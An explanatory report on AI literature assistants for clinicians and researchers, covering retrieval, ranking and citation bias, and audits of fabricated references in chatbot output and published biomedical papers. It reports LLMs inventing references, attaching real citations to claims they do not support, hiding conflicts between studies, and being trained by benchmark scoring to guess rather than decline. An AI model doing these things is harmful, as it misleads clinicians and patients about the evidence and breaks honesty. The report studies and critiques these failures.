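# AI literature assistants as gatekeepers of clinical and scientific evidence

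## How AI literature assistants work and where they can fail

An AI literature assistant finds, selects or summarises research papers in answer to a question. A clinician might ask whether a drug suits a patient with kidney disease, and a researcher might ask what earlier trials of a treatment found. These tools are built on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in answer to a prompt. Some are general chatbots, while others are made for the purpose, such as Elicit, which researchers use for literature reviews, and OpenEvidence, which many clinicians in the United States now consult. Before these tools, readers searched a database such as PubMed, the main public index of biomedical papers, and read some of the results. The assistant now does part or all of that searching and reading, so its design affects which studies readers learn about.

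The simplest design is an LLM that answers without searching the literature. It writes a reference as it writes any other text, by producing words likely to follow the ones before, so it can cite a paper that doesn't exist, with a plausible title and real researchers' names. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, found that GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, fabricated 78–90% of its citations when it answered this way.

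In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first fetches documents and then writes its answer from them. Asai and colleagues express this design as y, C = G(x, R(x, D)). A retriever R takes the question x and pulls passages from a collection D, and a generator G, the LLM, uses the question and those passages to write an answer y with citations C. Because G receives only the question and the retrieved passages, a study that the retriever leaves out can affect the answer only through whatever the LLM retained from its training.

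An agent searches repeatedly. *ScholarQuest* (2026) describes several such systems. PaSa searches, inspects papers and selects among them, while SPAR also follows citations from one paper to the next. In PaperScout, the model determines when and how to search again based on the results so far. OpenScholar, a RAG tool built by Asai and colleagues, falls between the two designs. It writes a draft, generates up to three comments on it, and searches again when a comment identifies missing content. Ai2, the non-profit institute that co-developed OpenScholar, says in its announcement *Now in Nature* (2026) that its newer work extends the approach to multi-step search. OpenScholar is the main example below because its developers published every step.

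Six kinds of failure can occur along the way.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Where it mainly arises |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | The title corresponds to no existing publication | An LLM answering from memory |
| Missed study | A relevant study never reaches the reader | Query, collection, retrieval |
| False or retracted source | The answer relies on a paper that is untrue or that a journal has formally withdrawn | Collection |
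| Skewed selection | The chosen papers differ systematically from the relevant literature as a whole | Ranking |
| Lost disagreement | The sources conflict and the summary hides it | Summary |
| Unsupported citation | A real source does not back the statement attached to it | Displayed citations |

### From the question to a pile of passages

A family doctor who wants to know whether measures against house dust mites help patients with asthma would, in a traditional database, translate the question into a Boolean string, which joins search terms with AND, OR and NOT. *An Introduction to Generative Artificial Intelligence for Academics* explains that an AI tool accepts the question in plain language and does the translation itself. For a question about caffeine and short-term memory, Google (2025) says that Scholar Labs, its AI search tool, could look for papers on caffeine intake, on memory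 retention and on particular age groups. The librarian Aaron Tay tried the tool within a day of its launch in November 2025 and saw it run 11 queries for one question (*Scholar Labs Early Review*). It found a paper that Tay knew existed only after he made the question more specific and restricted the dates to the last five years, and a doctor who did not already know of the paper would have no reason to try again.

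The wording of a question can change the answer even when the papers stay the same. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight LLMs, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, fixed sets of trial abstracts and asked matched questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another LLM then judged which way each answer took the evidence to point. Answers to the two phrasings agreed in 72.0% of pairs, compared with 76.2% for two answers to the same positive question. The negative phrasing therefore lowered agreement by about four percentage points, a real effect but smaller than the variation between runs. Someone who asks the identical question twice has nearly a one in four chance of getting a different verdict.

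OpenScholar is also limited by its collection, which holds 45 million open-access papers that its developers cut into blocks of 250 words. For papers behind a paywall, it can add only the abstract. If a trial of a mite-killing spray reports skin irritation only in the body of a subscription journal article, the tool cannot retrieve that fact. The collection in the published version stops at October 2024, though live searches of the web and of Semantic Scholar, a large index of papers, partly fill the gap.

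A collection can include retracted or outdated papers as well as omit relevant ones. Retracted papers keep circulating, and the attention a paper gets is not a reliable sign that it is sound. Färber, Coutinho and Yuan (2023), in *Biases in Scholarly Recommender Systems*, counted three retracted papers among the 100 that had drawn the most online attention as of November 2021. Old papers cause a milder version of this problem. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) tested LLMs on questions from Australian medicine leaflets, supplying them with PubMed abstracts from different years. The answers became less accurate and less consistent when very similar abstracts contradicted each other.

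Retrieval then narrows millions of blocks to a few hundred. OpenScholar converts every block into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with the question and takes the 100 blocks whose embeddings are closest to the question's. It also generates keywords from the question, collects the ten most-cited papers that Semantic Scholar returns for each keyword, and adds ten results from a web search limited to academic sites.

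A search tool can index a study and still not show it to the user. Tay describes a test of Google Scholar in which the index contained 97.2% of the papers that reviewers wanted. A realistic search query retrieved 72.6% of them, and only 46.4% appeared within the first 1,000 results, the most that Google Scholar displays. The problem is worse in Scholar Labs, because in Tay's trials it stopped after evaluating 300 results or finding 50 relevant papers.

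### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a search performs. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of all relevant studies that the search finds. Precision is the share of the returned studies that are relevant. Suppose 40 relevant studies exist and a tool returns 50 papers, of which 16 are relevant. Recall is 16 out of 40, or 40%, and precision is 16 out of 50, or 32%. The reader has to discard 34 irrelevant papers and cannot see the 24 relevant ones that the tool missed.

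How much precision and recall matter depends on the task. A doctor with three minutes between patients will read a handful of results at most, and one sound, recent review may settle the question, so high precision at the top of the list serves that doctor well. A systematic review, which tries to find and assess every relevant study by a method fixed in advance, calculates its conclusion from the whole set. If the missing trials are mostly ones that found no benefit, the review will overestimate the benefit. Reviewers therefore tolerate noise and fear omissions, as Tay puts it, but they can only screen so many irrelevant results. In another Google Scholar study that Tay describes, recall reached 92.9% at a precision of 0.13%, which means screening about 770 results for each relevant paper. Recall can matter to the doctor too, because even a search with high precision can miss the one study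 that found a serious harm.

AI search can raise recall considerably. *PARIS* (2026) cites a test of TrialMind, an LLM-based system for clinical evidence, on 100 published reviews covering 2,220 studies. TrialMind's searches found 71.1–83.4% of the studies, against 13.8–23.2% for human-written baseline searches. The baselines were weak, since no review team could accept a search that misses more than three quarters of the evidence, so the result is better evidence that TrialMind is useful than that it beats an expert librarian. TrialMind also missed about a fifth of the studies. However, researchers ordinarily overlook much of the earlier evidence too. Gøtzsche, in *Citation bias*, a history of selective citing in medicine, reports an analysis of 1,523 trial reports, which had cited fewer than a quarter of the earlier trials on their question.

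### Ranking, and the citing habits behind it

An LLM works poorly with hundreds of loosely relevant passages, so the tool ranks them and passes on only the best. In OpenScholar, a second model processes the question and each passage together and scores the passage's relevance. The system then adds a citation count, scaled for comparison, to that score and admits at most three passages per paper. The earlier keyword search also uses citation counts. This follows the practice of older search engines such as Google Scholar, which has long given citation counts heavy weight.

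Citation counts are attractive because they are easy to obtain and much-cited papers are often important. But they reflect what earlier authors chose to cite, and those choices favor positive results. *Scientific citations favor positive results* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 52 studies of this bias and found that papers with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as papers without them. The ratio was 2.7 where authors explicitly concluded that they had found support for their hypothesis. Other ways of sorting papers by their results gave ratios of 1.8 and 2.1, so the finding is commonly summarized as supportive papers receiving about twice as many citations. According to Gøtzsche, the same review found no relation between citations and research quality.

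Part of the citation advantage of significant results comes from the journals that publish them. In a study of 458 articles, Jannot, Agoritsas and colleagues (2013) found that significant results attracted 2.14 times as many citations as nonsignificant ones. After they adjusted for the prominence of the journal, the ratio fell to 1.14, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Gøtzsche objects that the adjustment hides the effect it should measure, because a significant result is one reason why a prominent journal accepts a paper. The dispute hardly matters for a ranking formula, which uses the citation count regardless of what produced it.

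Narrative reviews, which have no fixed search method, can overrepresent positive trials, as happened with dust mite control for asthma. Gøtzsche's group systematically reviewed the trials and found no effect on asthma; a later version of the review covered 55 randomised trials with 3,121 patients. The group then examined 38 narrative reviews that recommended physical measures against mites. Positive trials made up a larger share of the references than of the available literature in 27 of them, and a smaller share in one. The trial these reviews cited most had seven patients per group, and its reported benefit was an error. Gøtzsche is a party to this dispute, but other fields look similar. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* examined 28 reviews that favoured cholesterol-lowering diets for people with heart disease. Only one of the four randomised trials of these diets supported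 them, and 23 of the 28 reviews cited that trial and none of the others.

Citation bias can also favor unsupportive trials. Gøtzsche gives the example of reviews of pneumococcal vaccines, which cited unsupportive trials twice as readily as supportive ones, perhaps because the unsupportive trials were newer. A tool that gives weight to citation counts would disadvantage newer trials, which have had little time to be cited.

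Readers then reinforce the ranking they see. Färber and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which people concentrated on the first few results, and a study in which 65% of users clicked the first item that looked relevant without examining the whole list. Researchers cite the papers they find at the top, which raises those papers' citation counts and ranks them higher next time. Färber and Jatowt (2020), in *Citation Recommendation*, suggested that automated tools might help because they can search far more papers than any researcher knows, but warned that tools trained on past citations could add biases of their own. Agents that follow citation links from paper to paper have the same problem, because earlier authors chose those links.

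### The summary and its citations

The LLM now writes a few paragraphs from the remaining passages. Current models do this well when the passages agree, but they tend to understate conflicts. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, gave eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, small sets of PubMed abstracts that human reviewers had already classified. The models labelled 34.9% of the substantive conflicts, those that the abstracts leave unresolved, as apparent, meaning that differences in study conditions would explain them. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) reports that, in tests of six openly available models, swapping the positions of a correct and a contradictory document changed both the models' answers and their confidence. Ranking therefore influences the summary even among the papers that are included.

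As a last step, OpenScholar's LLM checks whether each scientific claim in the finished text has a supporting passage and inserts a citation where one is missing. A sentence may therefore be written before its source is chosen, and the closest available passage may address a related but different question. For example, a trial that measured mite allergen in mattresses could be cited for a claim about asthma attacks. This error is harder to spot than a fabricated title because the reference is real and the link works.

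Human authors make this error too. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations, meaning statements with a reference attached, against their sources. About one in six (16.9%) were wrong, and 8.0% were seriously wrong. A minor error might be "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a major error, the source does not support the claim at all. The rate has not improved since the 1980s. An often-repeated figure of one in four (25.4%) comes from the same researchers' earlier analysis, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). When they recalculated those older studies with the new method, which counts every use of a reference in the text, the estimate dropped to 17.0%.

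A fair test compares an AI tool with that record, not with perfection. OpenScholar did well by this standard in 2024. Asai and colleagues report that it cited sources about as accurately as human experts. Scientists who compared its answers with expert-written ones preferred OpenScholar's 51% of the time when it used a small model and 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o.

### When one tool both selects and summarises

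Tay separates "deep search" tools, which return a list of papers with a note on why each is relevant, from RAG and "deep research" tools, which write one answer across many papers. Scholar Labs is a deep search tool, so its users still see titles, dates and journals side by side, and may notice that two titles suggest opposite findings or that none of the papers is recent. RAG and deep research tools replace the list with prose and a few links, and the prose reads equally smoothly whether it draws on four trials or forty.

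Failures at separate steps can also hide one another. A tool might retrieve eight dust mite trials and rank five small, positive, much-cited ones at the top. The LLM may then summarise those five accurately, with real references that support each sentence and no disagreement left out, because all five are positive. The doctor would still be misled about what the 55 trials found overall. Opening the links would expose a fabricated reference or an unsupported citation, and perhaps a retraction notice, but not the other 50 trials. To find those, the doctor needs a separate search that does not depend on the same ranking.

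## References that do not exist: audits of chatbots and of published papers

Fabricated references are the easiest of these failures to count, because a checker only has to search for the title. Researchers have counted them in chatbot output and in published papers, where authors who relied on a chatbot may have left them. The results range from about four references in 100,000 to more than nine in ten. Much of that spread is real, since LLMs fabricate references at different rates and authors can remove errors before they publish. The rest comes from how closely researchers required a title to match a real one and which references they checked.

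### Why an LLM invents a reference

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the chatbots searched the web, and each gave a different title that was plausible but wrong. The researchers, mostly at OpenAI, trace such errors to two stages of building an LLM.

In the first stage, the LLM learns from its training text which strings of words are likely. That text repeats some things so often that the LLM learns them well, such as the layout of a reference, the journals that publish asthma trials and the names of people who run them. But no rule determines whether a particular title belongs to a real paper. The LLM must have met that title and retained it. Kalai and colleagues express the consequence as an inequality:

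err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the LLM's output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of statements the same LLM would misclassify if it had to sort valid statements from plausible errors, given equal numbers of each. |V| / |E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ measures a mismatch between the LLM's probabilities and the training text, which is usually small after this stage. For every real paper on house dust mites, one could make up thousands of believable titles, so |V| / |E| is close to zero for references. An LLM that often mistakes invented titles for real ones will therefore also write invented titles, at a rate at least about twice its misclassification rate.

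One special case is facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the LLM to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. By the same reasoning, an LLM should correctly reproduce the reference for a landmark trial that thousands of papers cite, but make mistakes with a small trial that appeared once in its training text. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) describes a test by Linardon and colleagues that fits this prediction. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression but 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

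In the second stage, developers refine the LLM and measure it on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An LLM with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by declining, so training for high scores rewards guesses. Resnik and Hosseini, in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (2026), doubt that the problem will ever disappear completely, because they see it as "inextricably linked to how LLMs operate". The analysis by Kalai and colleagues gives a little more reason for hope, because the inequality describes an LLM before the second stage, and an LLM that declined whenever it was unsure would not fabricate at all.

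References also suffer when a word in a paper's title is replaced with a synonym. Walters and Wilder (2023) point out in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* that a good synonym can improve an ordinary sentence but makes a paper harder to find when used in its title.

A fabricated reference can look real even to a careful reader. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, examines an AI-generated reference to a 2022 review of single-session treatments in mental health. The first author named does study such treatments, the co-authors have published with that author, and the volume and page numbers fit the journal and year, so a specialist might well think the review familiar. The DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers assign to papers, begins like the journal's real ones but leads nowhere.

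### Tests of chatbots, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, from the health effects of e-cigarettes to the original purpose of Stonehenge. They then searched for each of the 636 works cited. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Almost all the fabricated articles were attributed to real journals. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had a substantive error, most often in the year or the volume and page numbers.

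Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, set a task closer to medical research. They gave the July 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard the inclusion criteria from each of 11 systematic reviews of randomised trials on rotator cuff disease, a common shoulder problem. They counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong, so a badly garbled reference to a real trial could also be counted. The hallucination rates were 39.6% for GPT-3.5, 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Bard.

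Recall was also poor. GPT-3.5 found 11.9% of the 109 papers included in the reviews, GPT-4 found 13.7%, and Bard found none. Deleting every fabricated reference would still have left a reviewer with, at best, about one in seven of the relevant trials. Many of the real papers did not meet the criteria, because only 39% of those from GPT-3.5 and 49% of those from GPT-4 were randomised studies.

Those three systems are long out of date. Naser tested ten newer but mostly small LLMs, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, without retrieval. They produced 69,557 references in four fields. A program searched three databases for each reference and scored the best match from 0 to 100, with the title counting for 60% of the score and the authors and year for 20% each. It accepted references that scored 80 or more and counted the rest as hallucinated. By this measure, the share of hallucinated references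 ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5.

These figures overstate fabrication, because more than half of the supposed hallucinations were probably real papers cited with wrong details. Of the references that the program rejected, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. When Naser used an LLM with web search to look up 75 references in that band, it classified 71 as real papers. Lowering the cutoff to 65 reduces the range to 9.3–23.8% and Haiku 4.5's rate to 22.8%.

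Naser's rates for requests for "recent" and "seminal" papers don't fit the rest of the data, because both exceed the overall rate of 41.7%, which should lie between them. The control answers also don't support Naser's conclusion that LLMs fabricate references only on request. None of the 3,030 answers contained a reference, but the control prompt told the LLMs not to cite any papers, so the result shows only that they followed the instruction.

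The most practical finding is that agreement between LLMs, or between repeated runs of one LLM, can help filter out invented references. Only 16.5% of the titles named by just one LLM matched a real paper, compared with 87.4% of those named by two and 95.6% of those named by three or more. Repeating a request to one LLM worked almost as well. Of the references that appeared in only one of three runs, 28.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice. Repetition helps because invented references vary from run to run, while well-memorized papers recur. However, the filter also removes real papers that only one LLM names. These are likely to be less famous, so filtering would strengthen LLMs' existing bias toward prominent authors and papers.

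Topaz, Zhang and colleagues ran a broader test in April and July 2026 (*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, 2026). They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked LLMs from eight developers to supply it, again without web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched no known paper, and only 14.9% were correct in every detail checked. The five LLMs released in 2026 did better. Of their responses, 35.3% gave fabricated titles and 31.8% were fully correct.

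Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, fabricated 13.0%. Ministral 3B, a very small model, had the highest rate, at 98.4%.

The test was hard and perhaps unfair, because in 50 of the 69 passages the reference that the team removed was already a fabrication in the published paper, so there may have been no real paper that fitted the gap. An LLM has more room to name real papers when someone asks for reading on a topic. The 35.3% is a better guide to cases where authors write a sentence first and then ask for a source, as some certainly do, than to these broader requests.

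Even when the LLMs in this test named a real paper and gave a working identifier, they got the author list right only about half the time (51.7%). They typically named the first author correctly and invented the co-authors. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, found the same weakness in 108,000 references from nine LLMs. Author names were wrong far more often than any other part of the reference.

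Results for everyday products vary just as much. According to *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, the default version of ChatGPT-5 fabricated 195 of 2,736 references (7.13%) in answers about orthopaedic guidelines, and fewer than half of its references were fully correct. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 together fabricated 28.3% of 300 references on intensive care for brain injuries and strokes. Retrieval prevents most fabrication because the tool starts from a record it has fetched instead of generating one. Testers have found almost no fabricated references in OpenEvidence, for example.

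### The Lancet audit of biomedical papers

Invented references spread when authors copy them into published papers. In May 2026, Topaz and four colleagues published a research letter in *The Lancet* that counted such references in the biomedical literature. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), the researchers began with 2,471,758 papers, dated January 2023 to 18 February 2026, from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text articles. Of the 125.6 million references in these papers, the team kept the 97.1 million with a PubMed identifier, the number that PubMed assigns to each paper it indexes.

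CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the next steps. A program fetched the record behind each identifier and compared it with the reference as printed. Filters removed harmless mismatches, such as shortened titles. The program then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference counted as fabricated if none of the four contained its title, and as an ordinary error if the title existed but belonged to a different identifier.

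The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. It estimated the program's precision at 91%, which implies that about 360 of those references were real. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, had reservations about the evidence for that estimate. She told Retraction Watch that the team had validated its approach on 500 records but left out considerable detail about its methods (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

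News reports often confuse two rates from this audit. The first is the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference, which rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 between 1 January and 18 February 2026, roughly ten times the 2023 level. The second is the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. The widely quoted rise of "more than 12-fold" refers to this second rate. One paper in 277 is about 36 in 10,000, so an affected paper in early 2026 had about 1.6 fabricated references on average.

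Most affected papers (91%) had one or two fabricated references, but 246 had three or more. In a 2025 article on surgical techniques for urinary diversion, 18 of the 30 references that the program checked were fabricated, each on the paper's narrow subject and credited to real urologists. Review articles had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers, and busy clinicians rely heavily on reviews. Topaz says in Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) that some of the fabricated references already appear in systematic reviews that inform care.

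### Counting the excess

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers by searching for each reference's title rather than its identifier. A first search of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex matched 95.1% of the references. The team then used an LLM to set aside references to non-academic sources, such as news articles, cleaned up badly extracted titles and searched again, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the remaining references.

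Some titles always remain unmatched for innocent reasons, such as an obscure journal or a formatting fault. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not call any individual reference fabricated. They measured the unmatched share before LLMs came into wide use, treated it as the normal level of error, and attributed the later excess to LLMs. The excess had reached these levels by August 2025:

| Archive | Main contents | Excess share of references | Estimated number that month |
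|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |

To reach its best-known figure, 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, the team assumed that the trends up to August continued until the end of the year. Almost two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where the team examined only a 10% random sample. The figure is more reliable as an order of magnitude than as an exact count.

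Journals removed few of these references. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. In PubMed Central, rates of hallucinated references were clearly lower in the top tenth of journals by impact and clearly higher in the bottom tenth, but showed no steady trend in between. Readers can't rely on a journal's standing to avoid hallucinated references.

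The two audits' estimates of the share of references in PubMed Central that are fabricated differ by a factor of about 20. The Lancet team's rate for late 2025 was 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With an average of 39 checked references per paper, that is about 0.013% of references, compared with Zhao and colleagues' 0.27%.

The main reason is probably that the audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier. A paper that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so a fabricated reference could enter the Lancet sample only if it carried the identifier of an unrelated paper. The 23% of references that the team left out included those with no identifier, and most fabrications would be expected to be in that group. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report made this argument and added that publishers' software, rather than authors or chatbots, probably attached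 many of the wrong identifiers. If so, the Lancet audit caught mainly the fabrications that such software had mismatched. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) also notes that the team estimated the program's precision but not its recall, so the number of fabrications it missed among the references it checked is unknown.

Zhao and colleagues' method could overestimate or underestimate the number of fabricated references. The estimate would be too high if anything other than fabrication made titles harder to match after 2022, such as authors citing more sources that the databases don't cover. The team reports that its estimates held up under alternative checks. The estimate could be too low because the method counts a title as real if several papers cite it consistently in Google Scholar, so it can miss a fabrication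 that other authors have copied. It also misses references that pair a real title with invented authors. Because the method estimates only a total, editors can't use it to correct a particular paper.

A smaller investigation supports the higher range. Naddaf and Quill report that *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, a company that sells reference checks, sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. Software ranked the publications by how suspicious they looked, and journalists checked the top 100 by hand. In 65 of them, the journalists could not find the work cited in at least one reference. That is about one publication in 62, compared with one paper in 458 in the Lancet audit for the same year. The true rate could be higher, because the journalists checked only 100 publications. The result is also close to the smallest rise that Zhao and colleagues saw in any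 archive, where the share of papers with at least one such reference grew by about two percentage points. The samples differ, since *Nature*'s covered all subjects and included books, but the Lancet figure looks like a minimum.

Hand checks also show that a search for fabricated references can easily overcount them. Of the 100 most suspicious publications in *Nature*'s analysis, 22 had only genuine references and 13 remained unclear. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, found that most of the suspicious references were ordinary mistakes or acceptable variants. Careful checking confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026.

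### LLMs, paper mills and other causes

Neither large audit can show where a given fabricated reference came from. The timing suggests LLMs, since both counts rose steeply from mid-2024. Topaz's group attributed the delay after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to the 100 to 200 days a paper takes to get published, but that accounts for less than half of the delay. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise followed newer AI search and research tools, which add references automatically. This is speculation, and it is hard to reconcile with the evidence that retrieval reduces fabrication. Researchers may instead have taken a year or so to start trusting chatbots with their reference lists.

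More direct evidence comes from arXiv, where subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of LLM-assisted writing also had higher rates of fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44). The pattern held for individual papers. Small teams and authors with few earlier publications also had higher rates. The correlation could arise because careless authors both use LLMs more and check references less, but the LLM would still be the likely source of the fabricated references.

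Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, are another possible cause. The Lancet team found 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025 with the same two core authors. The papers contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the problem was concentrated in large open-access journals and publishers, where others have also found paper mills operating. The team also mentions deliberate misconduct and changes in journal indexing as possible causes.

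But paper mills probably don't account for most cases. If they did, many papers would probably be full of fabricated references, whereas in both audits most affected papers had only a few. In Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample, the share of papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by only 0.018 percentage points. Mills can also use LLMs, so a case may involve both.

Naddaf and Quill recount what may be a more typical case. Google Scholar alerted the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited a paper under his name that he didn't recognise. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference placed it in *Nature*, with a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper said that the team had used ChatGPT to find possible references and had checked them all, but that this one had slipped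 in during drafting. The journal corrected the reference in March 2026.

Fabricated references also make later checks less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of titles that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them. Someone who looks up such a title will find an entry and may conclude the paper exists.

### Checks, corrections and bans

The Lancet team wants publishers to check references automatically before peer review, and several have started. Naddaf and Quill report that Frontiers has built its own tool, which flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, and that IOP Publishing uses Grounded AI's software to screen submissions to all the journals it owns. One journal editor, Alison Johnston, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. For the AI conference ICLR 2026, the company GPTZero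 screened more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000 for checking by hand. *CiteAnchor* (2026) reports that NeurIPS 2026 also used automated checks and passed flagged references to human reviewers.

The head of Grounded AI says that the company's software flags about ten times as many problems in submissions as in published work, and takes this as a sign that publishers already catch a large share. This can be true even though Zhao and colleagues found that 85.3% of hallucinated references in preprints remained in the journal versions, because they followed only manuscripts that a journal eventually published. Editors may reject many of the worst manuscripts and still rarely correct the reference lists of those they accept.

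Current tools can't detect faulty citations on their own. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. Their manual check found problems in 33 references, such as a wrong DOI or a title that nobody could find, and the other 71 were sound.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
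|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

False alarms would matter even more in practice, because fabrications are much rarer in real reference lists than in this test. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central are fabricated, or 27 in every 10,000. If Hallucinator performed as it did in this test, it would catch about 24 of those 27 and also flag about 3,900 genuine references. Three documents are too few to estimate these error rates precisely, but an editor would clearly need a person to check the flags. Many false alarms arose because the tools misread a PDF's layout or searched incomplete databases, so stricter formats and complete identifiers would help.

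Better checks at submission cannot correct papers already in print. Columbia Nursing reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the Lancet audit. Editors and ethicists disagree about how publishers should respond. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of leading medical journals, argue for retracting any paper that contains a hallucinated reference, because authors are responsible for the whole text and the threat of retraction would make them check it. Topaz would retract a paper only if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions, and thinks a correction is more proportionate for a paper with one or two incidental ones.

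Resnik and Hosseini judge a fabricated reference by its role in the paper. Inventing references may amount to research misconduct when they serve as data, as they can in a review or a study of citation patterns. This seems the most workable rule for clinical evidence, because a fabricated trial can change the result of a systematic review, while a fabricated source for an opening remark about how common asthma is changes nothing that a doctor would act on. But misconduct normally requires intent, and an editor can rarely tell from a reference list whether an author meant to deceive.

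In May 2026 the preprint server arXiv announced a one-year ban for anyone whose submission shows "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked LLM output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, gave fabricated references and leftover chatbot comments as examples, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. CERN Courier (2026) describes the policy as a "one-strike rule". Moderators were already stopping some of these papers. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected and found that fabricated references were 4.5 times as common in them as in accepted manuscripts, but estimated that 78.8% of fabricated references still got through.

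Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, too early to show any effect. The ban would do little for clinicians directly, because arXiv mainly serves physics, mathematics and computer science, and most papers clinicians read are never posted there.

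## Citations that do not support the claim, and whether clinicians check them

A citation to a real paper can fail to support a claim in several ways. Suppose an AI literature assistant writes for a doctor: "In patients over 75 with type 2 diabetes, drug A prevents heart attacks." The sentence is invented, but any of these real-looking papers could end up as its citation:

- A trial found that drug A prevents heart attacks, but its patients were in their fifties.
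- A trial in patients over 75 found that drug A lowers blood sugar. The researchers did not count heart attacks.
- A study of medical records found fewer heart attacks among patients over 75 who took drug A. Doctors may have prescribed the drug mainly to fitter patients, so the association does not show that the drug prevented anything.
- A study of drug A's cost mentions in its introduction that the drug prevents heart attacks at this age. The researchers took this from elsewhere and did not test it.

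The sentence could still be true in every case, but the doctor could not learn that from the cited paper.

### SourceCheckup

Experts take a long time to check by hand whether sources support the claims that cite them, so a team based mainly at Stanford University automated the process. The preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting test, SourceCheckup. *Nature Communications* published a later version of the paper in 2025.

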